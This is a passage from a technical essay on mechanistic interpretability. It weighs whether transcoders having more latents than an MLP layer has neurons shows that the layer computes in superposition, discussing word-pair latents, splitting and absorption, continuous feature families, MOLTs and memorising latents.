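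They tested the 1,500 word pairs that occur together most often relative to how common each word is. For each pair, they collected 1,600 texts containing both words, 800 with only the first word, and 800 with only the second. In each of the model's first six layers, they looked for the neurons and the transcoder latents that best distinguished texts with both words from texts with only one. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

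The best single latent had an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.988, depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also give a mean of 0.988 for neurons, and conclude that they can't tell from AUC alone whether the transcoder has found anything the neurons lack. But in their layer-by-layer results, neurons score that high only when eight are used together, with AUCs between 0.982 and 0.991. The best single neuron scored between 0.854 and 0.891.

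A high AUC is weak evidence in either case, because it measures only linear separability, and an AND is already linearly separable in the layer's input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore took the best single unit for each pair and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. The table gives the share of pairs for which this was true, and includes two other models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

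| Model | Units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder latents | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder latents, Matryoshka training | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder latents, ordinary TopK training | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in the shared MLP | 0.9% |

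The first two rows are the best direct evidence for the counting argument. For each of about 1,130 pairs, some latent in Gemma 3 4B's early layers specialises in that pair, and no neuron appears to. If the model computes these pairs in its MLP layers, it must use neurons that also serve other purposes, as superposed computation requires. But the six layers have 61,440 neurons, far more than the number of pairs, so concluding that the layers compute more functions than they have neurons requires assuming that the many untested pairs, and other rare combinations, behave similarly. The search also favoured the latents, since there were about 13 of them for every sign-split neuron.

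The Qwen results make that assumption harder to accept. Both transcoders imitated the same layers with 262,144 latents, and their AUCs were similar. They differed mainly in that Matryoshka training also requires smaller subsets of the latents to imitate the layer on their own, which raised the match rate from 2.6% to 21.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the increase to the training method more than to the quality of the latents. The number of word-pair latents in a transcoder is therefore a poor estimate of how many word pairs the layer computes.

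The result from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, is more encouraging for the packing hypothesis and does not depend on a dictionary. Each layer has a shared MLP of 2,112 neurons and 128 small MLPs of 704 neurons each, called experts, of which only eight are used on any token. The layer is therefore larger and sparser than Gemma 3 4B's. For a fifth of the pairs, the best neuron among the experts behaved like a word-pair latent. This is roughly what one would expect if narrower models pack such functions together because they have too few neurons. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence as preliminary.

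Another doubt is that an earlier step, rather than the MLP layer, may combine the two words. At "security", the layer can respond to "social" only because attention has already brought in information from the earlier token. How much an attention head brings in depends on both tokens. If a head brings in more from "social" at "security" than at other words, a linear read-off of the MLP layer's input could detect the pair. From the second layer on, an earlier MLP layer could also have combined the words. The latents did about equally well in all six layers, and since the model needs to compute a pair only once, most of them probably detect the result of an earlier computation.

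Ameisen and colleagues found a latent for "Michael Jordan" in the first MLP layer of their 18-layer model. No earlier MLP could have combined the two words, but attention could have. To establish that the MLP layer combines them, one would have to show that the best linear probe on its output detects the pair much more accurately than the best linear probe on its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents the word pairs that their transcoders detect.

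## The case that only the layer's inputs and outputs are superposed

A transcoder can need far more latents than a layer has neurons simply because the layer's input holds features in superposition, even if the layer computes no nonlinear function.

Consider a layer that receives two numbers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix M. The input holds three features, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Only one feature is active at a time, so the input is x = a dₖ, where a is the strength of feature k. Now build a transcoder with three latents, each of which reads one feature's direction and writes that direction's image under M:

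TC(x) = Σⱼ ReLU(dⱼ · x) M dⱼ

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. When feature 1 is active with strength a, latent 1 receives an input of a, and the other two receive −a/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The transcoder outputs a M d₁, exactly as the layer does. It has an L0 of 1 and an FVU of zero, and every latent has a clear meaning, even though the layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

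The match depends on how the features occur in the data. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, their latents each have an activation of ½, and the transcoder's output is half as large as the layer's.

If exactly one feature is always active, with strength 1, the formula ⅔ d₁ · x + ⅓ gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two. A linear read-off of the input can then find whatever latent 1 marks, so premise 3 of the counting argument fails. If strengths vary down to zero, every linear formula is off by at least ⅙ on some input, and the latent's ReLU helps by removing interference between the features. But this happens in the transcoder, not in the layer. The layer's output is a linear function of its input, so no linear read-off of the output can do better than a linear read-off of the input. Premise 4 then fails, because the layer does not compute what the transcoder computes.

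The same thing can happen at the size of a real model. Suppose a layer only rotates a vector of 2,560 numbers, the width Gemma 3 4B uses, and the vector holds 262,144 features in random directions, with 20 of them active at strength 1 on each token. Reading one feature's direction picks up interference of about √(20/2,560), or 0.09, from the others. If each latent has a threshold of ½, only about one token in 500 turns on any wrong latent, and the transcoder leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained. A plain MLP could perform this rotation with 5,120 neurons, because two ReLU neurons that read t and −t can together pass t through unchanged, so the transcoder would have 51 latents per neuron.

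### One neuron behind many latents

MLP layers do more than pass features along, but the latent count can also be misleading when neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron adds ReLU(w · x − ½) v to the output, where w is the sum of k perpendicular feature directions. At most one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. The neuron ignores features with strength ½ or less and responds to a stronger one in the same way, whichever of the k it is.

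A transcoder can imitate this neuron perfectly with k latents, where latent j computes ReLU(dⱼ · x − ½) and all the latents share the decoder direction v. If k is 100, the transcoder has a hundred latents with different encoders, active on different texts. Each is nonlinear in the strength of its feature, and the best linear formula for it is off by ⅛. But whichever feature is active, the layer's output contains only a multiple of v, so no read-off can recover the feature from the output. By the criterion used here, the layer has not computed the hundred functions separately.

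If each feature instead drove its own combination of neurons, a read-off could tell the outputs apart, and the layer might be computing in superposition, as in the design with random subsets. The common decoder direction rules this out for the shared neuron.

A single latent that reads w would fit just as well and be just as sparse, so in this pure case the training objective doesn't favor the hundred latents. It does favor them if the layer also passes the features along. A plain transcoder then needs a latent for each feature anyway, and if the features are simply on or off, that latent can write both M dⱼ and the neuron's contribution. With a separate latent for the neuron, two latents would be active instead of one.

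Real neurons sometimes produce the same output for unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A transcoder could easily give these cases separate latents.

It is less clear how often transcoders do this. In a 262,144-latent transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an average of 2.5 latents per neuron that had a close match. Usually one latent matched each sign of the neuron's activation, sometimes with a second copy. These latents typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same contexts. That looks like modest splitting, but their method would miss most latents of the kind described here. A latent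 that reads one of k perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with the neuron's input weights, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.58 for three. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a match only if its similarity was at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder.

### What a linear path removes

A skip transcoder can reproduce the purely linear layer exactly without any latents, because its extra term, W_skip x, equals the layer's output when W_skip equals M. Without this term, a transcoder with K active latents can write along at most K directions on any one token, whereas an MLP layer's output may change along many more when its input changes slightly. Paulo and colleagues believe the skip term removes the need for latents that redundantly represent the linear map.

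The gain on Pythia-160M was substantial except in the first layer, where the plain transcoder already explained 99.4% of the variance. The table gives the results for the other layers tested, numbered from zero.

| Layer | Variance explained: plain transcoder | Variance explained: skip transcoder | Share of the remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.7% | 85.3% | 24% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 87.4% | 51% |
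| 6 | 77.8% | 86.5% | 39% |
| 8 | 85.2% | 90.3% | 34% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 88.8% | 28% |

So a linear map could supply between a quarter and a half of what the plain transcoders missed. This doesn't show how many latents in a plain transcoder are used to approximate the linear part of the layer's computation. Paulo and colleagues kept the dictionary size fixed, so any latents freed by the skip term could be used for something else.

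The skip term is linear, so it also can't reproduce the shared neuron's response, which stays at zero until a feature's strength passes ½ and then rises. The hundred latents fit that neuron exactly with W_skip at zero, so a skip transcoder can still use them. A skip transcoder with more latents than neurons is therefore better evidence than a plain one, but the same objection applies.

### Why neurons might not share functions

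These examples show that superposed inputs and outputs could account for the extra latents. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives reasons to expect this in practice. Linsefors believes that a typical transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream (the vector that passes through the model's blocks and to which each sublayer adds its output) but not in its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

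One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, the first six MLP layers have 61,440 neurons in total, and they all write to the same 2,560 dimensions of the stream. That is 24 neurons per dimension, before counting what attention adds. The stream has to hold whatever any later layer may use, while a neuron's activation is used once, in its own layer.

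Another reason is that if features are superposed only in the residual stream, a neuron with a single function can remove some of the interference. Its threshold can be above the usual noise, so that it stays at zero until its feature is present. A neuron with many functions can't do this as easily, because when it fires, all of those functions get some of its activation.

In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq worked out how such errors build up when a network computes in superposition over several layers. An inactive circuit has no activations, but its weights are still part of the network's shared matrices, so whatever leaks into it from active circuits returns to them as noise in the next layer. As a result, the number of circuits that fit grows only with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features it can merely store grows exponentially. The largest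 errors first appear in the second layer, so toy networks with one computing layer don't have them and are weak evidence about deep models.

For circuits with one neuron per layer, the typical error relative to the signal is of order √(zT)/D, where T is the number of circuits, z is the number active at once, and D is the number of neurons in each layer. The estimate for the worst case is √(z²T log T)/D. With 10,240 neurons and 20 active circuits, and with the unknown constants set to one, the errors are:

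| Circuits | Circuits per neuron | Typical error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| 262,144 | 25.6 | 0.22 | 3.5 |

The formulas are for a network without a residual stream, so they give only a rough idea of the problem in Gemma. They suggest that noise is a much better argument against 25 functions per neuron than against two. At 25, an average function would still be usable, but the worst errors would be several times the size of the signal.

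A network can reduce the noise by doing the same computation on several neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq's design copies each small circuit's neuron onto S neurons of the large network, and no two circuits share more than one of these neurons, so one circuit can leak at most 1/S of its signal into another. Hänni and colleagues designed layers that only correct errors. Both methods use neurons that could have computed something else, and Linsefors thinks error correction is probably not worth that loss. Her remaining reason for thinking that only the layer's inputs and outputs are superposed is that Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, which splits a model's weights into simple components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

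These arguments are about what training would favor, and they depend on how much a slightly unreliable extra function improves the model. If many rare functions are each useful even with errors, training might favor computing them despite the noise.

Linsefors also addresses the objection that language models store more facts than they have neurons. The objection holds only if each fact needs its own function. To recall a fact, a model only has to score the right answer above the alternatives. Suppose 100 subjects are evenly spaced around a circle, and each subject's answer is a quarter turn further around. A layer that rotates the circle by 90 degrees then gives the right answer the highest score for every subject, though some wrong answers score almost as high. It stores 100 facts in two dimensions with no nonlinear function.

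Real facts don't follow such a regular pattern, and storing arbitrary pairings takes parameters. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building, without training, an MLP that stores F facts using on the order of F log F parameters. This is the best possible rate, and earlier researchers found that language models come close to it. If the constant factor is one, 262,144 facts need only as many parameters as about 600 Gemma 3 4B neurons have. The number of facts should therefore be compared with the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons.

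Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model could recall many facts this way by combining a smaller set of neurons, each with a job that people can describe. This result fits Linsefors's view but doesn't establish it. Whatever its individual neurons represent, a layer would have computed those facts by the criterion used here if a linear read-off could recover each one accurately from the layer's output but not from its input.

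### Structure that the model does not use

A transcoder learns from the activations that ordinary text produces, and some patterns in those activations come from the text itself. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A model with limited capacity can't use every regularity in its training data, but the unused ones still leave traces in its activations.

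They mainly criticize methods such as SAEs that study one layer's activations in isolation. They consider transcoders an improvement because transcoders use information from two places in the model, but they agreed when a reader suggested that transcoders have similar problems. The reader gave the example of an MLP that rotates a plane in which all the data happen to lie along a complicated curve. A transcoder would divide the curve into pieces, with latents for each, and map every piece to its rotated position, even though the MLP's rotation doesn't depend on the curve.

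Another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples is a bigger problem for the counting argument. Suppose a model represents objects that are blue or red and square or circular, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one latent for each of these four properties has two latents active per object. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as blue square, also has four latents, but only one is active per object, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

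They describe this as a problem for SAEs, but it also arises for a transcoder trained on a linear layer. Let b be 1 when the object is blue and q be 1 when it is square. The latent for blue squares computes ReLU(b + q − 1) and writes the sum of the layer's outputs for "blue" and "square". Four such latents, one for each combination of color and shape, fit the layer perfectly. Each latent computes an AND, which no linear read-off can recover from the input with an error below ¼, but the layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

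A dictionary with a separate latent for each of ten colours and ten shapes has 20 latents, two of which are active for an input with one colour and one shape. A dictionary with a latent for each combination has 100 latents, only one of which is active for the same input. A wider dictionary can therefore be sparser by listing combinations. This advantage disappears when several colours and several shapes are present together. With three of each, nine combination latents would be active, compared with six separate latents.

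Every token has one current word and one previous word, which is the structure that favors latents for combinations. A plain transcoder might therefore learn word-pair latents from a layer that only passed both words along. This weakens some of the best evidence for the counting argument, the word-pair latents in Gemma 3 4B that had no counterpart among the neurons.

### Combinations that a linear layer cannot produce

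The best reply is that some latents respond to combinations the layer must have detected, because its output depends on them. The digit-pair latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example, since no layer could get the last digit of a sum by adding a separate contribution for each digit.

One could check other latents in a similar way by comparing the layer's average output in four sets of texts: those with both words of a pair, only the first, only the second, and neither. If the layer handles the words separately, and nothing before it has combined them, the average for "both" plus the average for "neither" equals the sum of the other two. Any difference between these sums is the part of the output that depends on the combination. In the example with coloured shapes, the decoder directions for blue squares and red circles likewise have the same sum as those for red squares and blue circles,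 which suggests that the latents only repackage separate properties.

If enough word-pair latents passed this check, neither the linear layer nor the shared neuron would explain them, but a layer could still produce a large family of combinations with little computation. For example, 1,000 gated neurons could share the same first reading, which is positive in computer code and close to zero elsewhere, while their second readings pass along 10,000 superposed features, of which about five are active at a time. One can then read the AND of "code" with any of the 10,000 features from the layer's output, with a typical error of about √(5/1,000), or 0.07. By the criterion used here, the 1,000 neurons have computed 10,000 functions, but a simpler description is that the layer decides whether the text is code and applies one linear map.

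Combinations that all share a member are therefore weak evidence that unrelated functions share neurons. Word pairs would be stronger evidence because no single switch could explain "social security" and thousands of other phrases.

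## The case that many latents divide up a few functions

The counting argument depends on the latents being distinct. But when researchers train a wider dictionary on the same layer, some of the extra latents may only split a function that a single latent computed in the narrower dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues observed this in the SAEs they trained on their one-layer model, and called it feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that decode to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. Another of their SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

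They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarize, and they didn't regard the narrow latents as artifacts. In support of this, the narrow latents differ in which words they promote as well as in when they fire. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier". However, as with the coloured shapes, a layer that only adds one contribution for "the" and another for machine learning would produce much the same pattern.

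Feature absorption is a less regular kind of splitting, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its examples because a more specific latent covers them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and deleting its contribution greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. Deleting that contribution had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent.

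A sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short" both are active at strength 1, so the penalty is 2. If the "short" latent writes both directions, the other latent can stay off, which cuts the penalty to 1 with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty also falls steadily for partial absorption. If the "short" latent takes over a share δ of the general direction, the average penalty from the two latents is

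p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is how often both features are present and p₁₀ is how often only the general one is. The same algebra works for a transcoder if its latents write the layer's responses to the two features and those responses simply add.

With enough latents, every word starting with S could have its own, and the general "starts with S" latent would never fire. Thousands of latents would then have replaced one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. It is less clear how common absorption is in transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, although changes to the training can induce them.

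### How much of a larger dictionary is new

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to tell whether a larger SAE's latents add information or redescribe what a smaller SAE already represents. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent carried new information if adding it reduced the smaller SAE's error. If the error increased, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by whether their decoder directions closely matched one in the smaller SAE.

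When the SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. Most of the added latents at this size therefore captured new information, which is evidence against the idea that extra latents only split old ones. However, further growth brought diminishing improvements. Over the whole range, the number of latents grew 128-fold while the squared error fell by 58%, and the last doubling reduced the error by only 6%.

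Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents to see what those latents were made of. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini correctly picked that latent out of five 73% of the time.

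The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its 2,304 pieces account for much, but not all, of what the 49,152 latents write. The analysis also leaves out what the latents read. A transcoder latent could write a sum of common pieces and still detect a combination that the layer had to compute, in which case its function could not be divided up even though its output could.

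### Continuous families

Some properties, such as years, colours and temperatures, vary continuously, so there is no natural number of latents for them. A circle in two dimensions needs only four latents, one for each direction along each axis. But when Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, each latent covered a short arc, and the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

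They worried that a large SAE might use its latents on such families instead of finding rarer features. They modeled how an SAE divides its latents among features. In the model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a family with n latents falls as n^−β. The number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N when β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller, because common families take a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a continuous family, with α at 0.5 and β much lower, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

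Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the families. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when they let the points' distance from the center vary, as the intensity of real features does, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider this probably the strongest argument against the worry. Tight tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical decoder directions, and they found few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but they left the question open.

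Newer evidence suggests that SAEs divide continuous families in a real model, though less cleanly than in the circle experiment. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each family, they added latents one at a time and checked how well the chosen group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the group had more latents than the family had dimensions. In the family of years, some latents tracked the final digit, firing on every tenth year, and others tracked the decade. Many latents overlapped, so they were partly redundant as well as narrow. These results cover only a handful of families, so they don't show how much of a whole dictionary goes to such families.

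A transcoder could split a family of years in the same way, as in the earlier example of a layer that only rotates a curve.

### Why a curved neuron can need several latents

Another cause is specific to transcoders. A ReLU latent's output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, while a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the input. If both readings equal x, and x is positive and large enough for the nonlinearity to leave it nearly unchanged, the neuron outputs about x², a curve that no single ReLU latent can match.

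Several ramps can approximate it. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces and join the points on the curve with straight lines:

x² ≈ (1/n) ReLU(x) + (2/n) Σₖ ReLU(x − k/n), with k running from 1 to n − 1

The error is largest in the middle of each piece, where it equals 1/(4n²) for n pieces. It is 0.01 with five pieces and about 0.001 with 16. Each piece takes one latent, and all the latents read from the same direction and write to the same direction. One neuron can therefore require 16 latents without any superposition.

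This effect is probably small for a single curve. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one well-placed ramp leaves about 1.6% of the variance unexplained. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared on one layer of Gemma 3 4B left between 11% and 22% unexplained, so they had larger errors to reduce first. Stacked ramps also make several latents active at once, which a limit on L0 discourages.

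A gated neuron's two readings usually differ, however, which gives the transcoder a sparser option. Suppose the neuron multiplies p by q, and q is about 1 in legal text and about 3 in recipes. Within each kind of text, the output is a multiple of p, so one latent can fit it linearly in legal text and another in recipes, with only one active at a time. Both latents would be easy to describe, even though the neuron performs only one multiplication.

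Addition provides a larger example. Suppose a layer's input represents each of two digits as a point on a circle, with the ten digits evenly spaced. The angle for the last digit of the sum is the sum of the two angles, A and B, and its coordinates are

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

These formulas contain four products. Two gated neurons can compute each product exactly, one for each sign of the first reading, so eight neurons handle all 100 ordered pairs of digits. A ReLU transcoder could fit the same layer with 100 latents, one per pair, with only one active for any input. Each latent would compute an AND that no linear read-off could recover from the input. But the layer's output is two numbers, which are the same for 6 + 9 as for 7 + 8, so no read-off could recover the individual pairs from the output either.

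This weakens the evidence from the digit-pair latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The layer must do something nonlinear to add digits, but it needn't compute a separate function for every pair.

### Units that apply a whole linear map

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, give addition as an example of how transcoders "shatter" a computation into very small pieces. They consider the lookup-table description accurate in a sense, but think it misses the geometry that makes the calculation simple. Their alternative, abbreviated MOLT, replaces the layer with

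f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

Each unit in a MOLT, called a transform, has a switch and a matrix. The switch reads one direction eₜ and compares it with a threshold bₜ. When the switch is on, the unit applies the matrix UₜVₜ to the whole input. A latent always writes the same direction, but the direction a transform writes can vary with the input. If the matrix has rank 1, so that it reads one direction and writes one direction, the unit is essentially a gated neuron. A MOLT can therefore use one unit to represent a product that a transcoder has to build from several ramps.

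Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, matching the number of parameters and the amount of training. At the same L0, the MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million latents.

They also compared Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how a layer's output changes with small changes in its input. On the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, the MOLTs matched the real layer's Jacobian substantially better than the transcoders did, and the transcoders' match got worse as they grew. We would expect this decline if the extra latents imitate the layer's outputs in ever finer pieces without reproducing how the layer computes them.

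Comparing by L0 favors the MOLTs, because a transform is much bigger than a latent. The transforms' ranks ranged from 32 to 512, and in the mixture that Lindsey and colleagues used, the average transform has as many parameters as about 83 latents. The MOLTs' advantage over the largest transcoders is harder to explain this way, since the smallest MOLTs had about 1/32 as many parameters. Assuming the same mixture of ranks, those MOLTs had fewer than 4,000 transforms, while the largest transcoders had 10 million latents.

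So the number of units needed to imitate a layer depends heavily on what one unit can do, and a large number of latents may be due as much to the limits of a ReLU latent as to anything in the layer. The layer may still compute more than 4,000 functions, because a switch combined with a matrix of rank 512 can make many combinations readable at once. MOLTs also leave it to SAEs to identify the features in the layer's inputs and outputs, and some of the transforms have no clear interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

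In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders. Its matrices can have full rank because they share parameters. Oldfield and colleagues argue that wide sparse MLPs such as transcoders reconstruct the original layer too poorly to be trusted as replacements for it.

### Dividing neurons into clusters

If latents divide up the layer's functions, we should be able to organize them by the neurons they divide. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For each of 50 random neurons, they sorted the inputs that activated it into 16 clusters, based on which other neurons were also active. They then gave Claude Sonnet examples from two of a neuron's clusters and asked which one a new text belonged to. Claude was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used a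 transcoder's latents to define the clusters, Claude was right 94% of the time. A neuron's activations therefore seem to fall into groups that make sense, and grouping them by latents works about as well.

They also trained a transcoder that has to divide up neurons. Each neuron gets 16 latents, which can be active only when that neuron is among the most active in the layer. This transcoder copied the layer's output slightly less accurately than an ordinary one (FVU of 0.221 versus 0.195), but it preserved the model's predictions better (KL divergence of 1.15 versus 1.29).

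This shows that subdivided neurons can do nearly everything a transcoder does, but ordinary transcoders may still work differently. When a latent in the ordinary transcoder fired, the neuron with the closest weights was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. That is a strong association, but in the other 36% of cases the latent fired when its closest neuron wasn't especially active, so many latents are more than slices of one neuron.

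### Latents that combine neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red" and examined which neurons in layer 22 contributed to the answer. Three were active, and none was specific to red. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "display" and "redirect". Neuron 7405 responds to colours in general, and neuron 10102 responds to words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

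One of their transcoders had latents that responded most strongly only to the word "red". The decoder direction of one was approximately

0.68 v₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 v₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 v₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 v₄₁₃₇

where each v is the direction that the neuron writes. The two extra neurons respond to short words like "rid" and "rip" and to the letter R. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For another "red" latent, four neurons gave 0.78 and neuron 5039 alone gave 0.58. The matches are good but incomplete, with 28% and 39% of the squared length of the two decoder directions left over.

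Arguably, such a latent only describes in finer detail what the neurons do. The layer adds up its neurons' outputs without applying a further threshold to the total, so the step that keeps the latent off for "transparent" happens only in the transcoder. There are also about seven quadrillion ways to choose four of the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons, so being a sum of four neurons does not set a latent apart. A "red" latent counts as a computed function only if "red" can be read off more accurately from the layer's output than from its input. That seems unlikely here, because the texts that activate these latents most strongly contain the word "red" at the current token, which the input probably already reveals. A different transcoder for the same layer described the same prompt with latents that matched the three neurons, and had no separate "red" latent among those that mattered.

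The opposing argument is that computation in superposition should look very much like this. In the design with random subsets, every neuron is ambiguous, and a function can be read only by combining neurons that have little else in common. Neurons 5039, 7405 and 10102 fit that description, since each responds to several things but they have red in common. If later layers use the combined direction to tell red from everything else that activates neuron 5039, the layer has provided a signal that none of the neurons provides alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the case as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix together, but are unsure what their results imply for computation in superposition.

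Even if the layer itself computed every such combination as a function, there might be far fewer functions than latents. Suppose each sign-split neuron had 16 clusters, and each function appeared as a cluster in four of these neurons. The layer would then compute 20,480 × 16 / 4, or about 82,000 functions. That would be superposed computation on a large scale, with four functions per sign-split neuron. But it would still be less than a third of the 262,144 latents in the widest Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. The researchers chose the figure of 16 rather than measuring it, so the true number could be higher or lower.

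## The case that many latents are products of training the dictionary

Some latents may correspond to nothing the layer does, unlike those that cover part of one neuron's function or combine several neurons. Training rewards a transcoder for matching the layer's outputs on a body of text with few active latents, and a latent can help with that even if the layer performs no corresponding computation. Premise 4 of the counting argument fails for such latents.

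### A latent that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Two neurons per number do this exactly, so the layer doesn't need superposition. In the training data, each xᵢ has a fixed chance of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the neurons almost perfectly, with one latent for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side.

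Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, p, which is 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a new latent, which adds

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output. Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent's activation is 1 on p, so it writes the right answer by itself, and it stays at zero if only one or two of the three numbers are nonzero.

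The layer doesn't treat p differently from any other input. When every entry of the input is zero or one, the output equals the input, so "the first three are all on" is no easier to read from the output than from the input. By the criterion used here, the layer has not computed that function, although the transcoder has a latent for it.

According to Olah, such latents form only if the training data repeats an input and the training objective rewards sparsity. The memorising latent reduces the number of latents that p activates from three to one. Since p makes up 5% of the data, this reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.1. The benefit is roughly this reduction multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the penalty, their product determined whether memorising latents formed.

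Memorising p also causes errors on other inputs, because the three ordinary latents now have to stay off when the input is p. The latent for x₁ could do this by reading x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃, which is −0.2 on p but still equals x₁ when the other two numbers are zero. But it would then fire by mistake when x₂ alone is negative. Olah found that the ordinary latents had rotated in a similar way. Memorising an input is therefore worthwhile only if the input is common enough for the benefit to outweigh the added errors.

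Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and cookie notices. In many published transcoders, a typical token activates around 50 latents, so a latent that handled a repeated token by itself could save dozens of activations. The number of such latents would depend on the training text and the width of the dictionary, and could exceed the number of neurons without being evidence about the layer.

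### Matching the layer's derivatives

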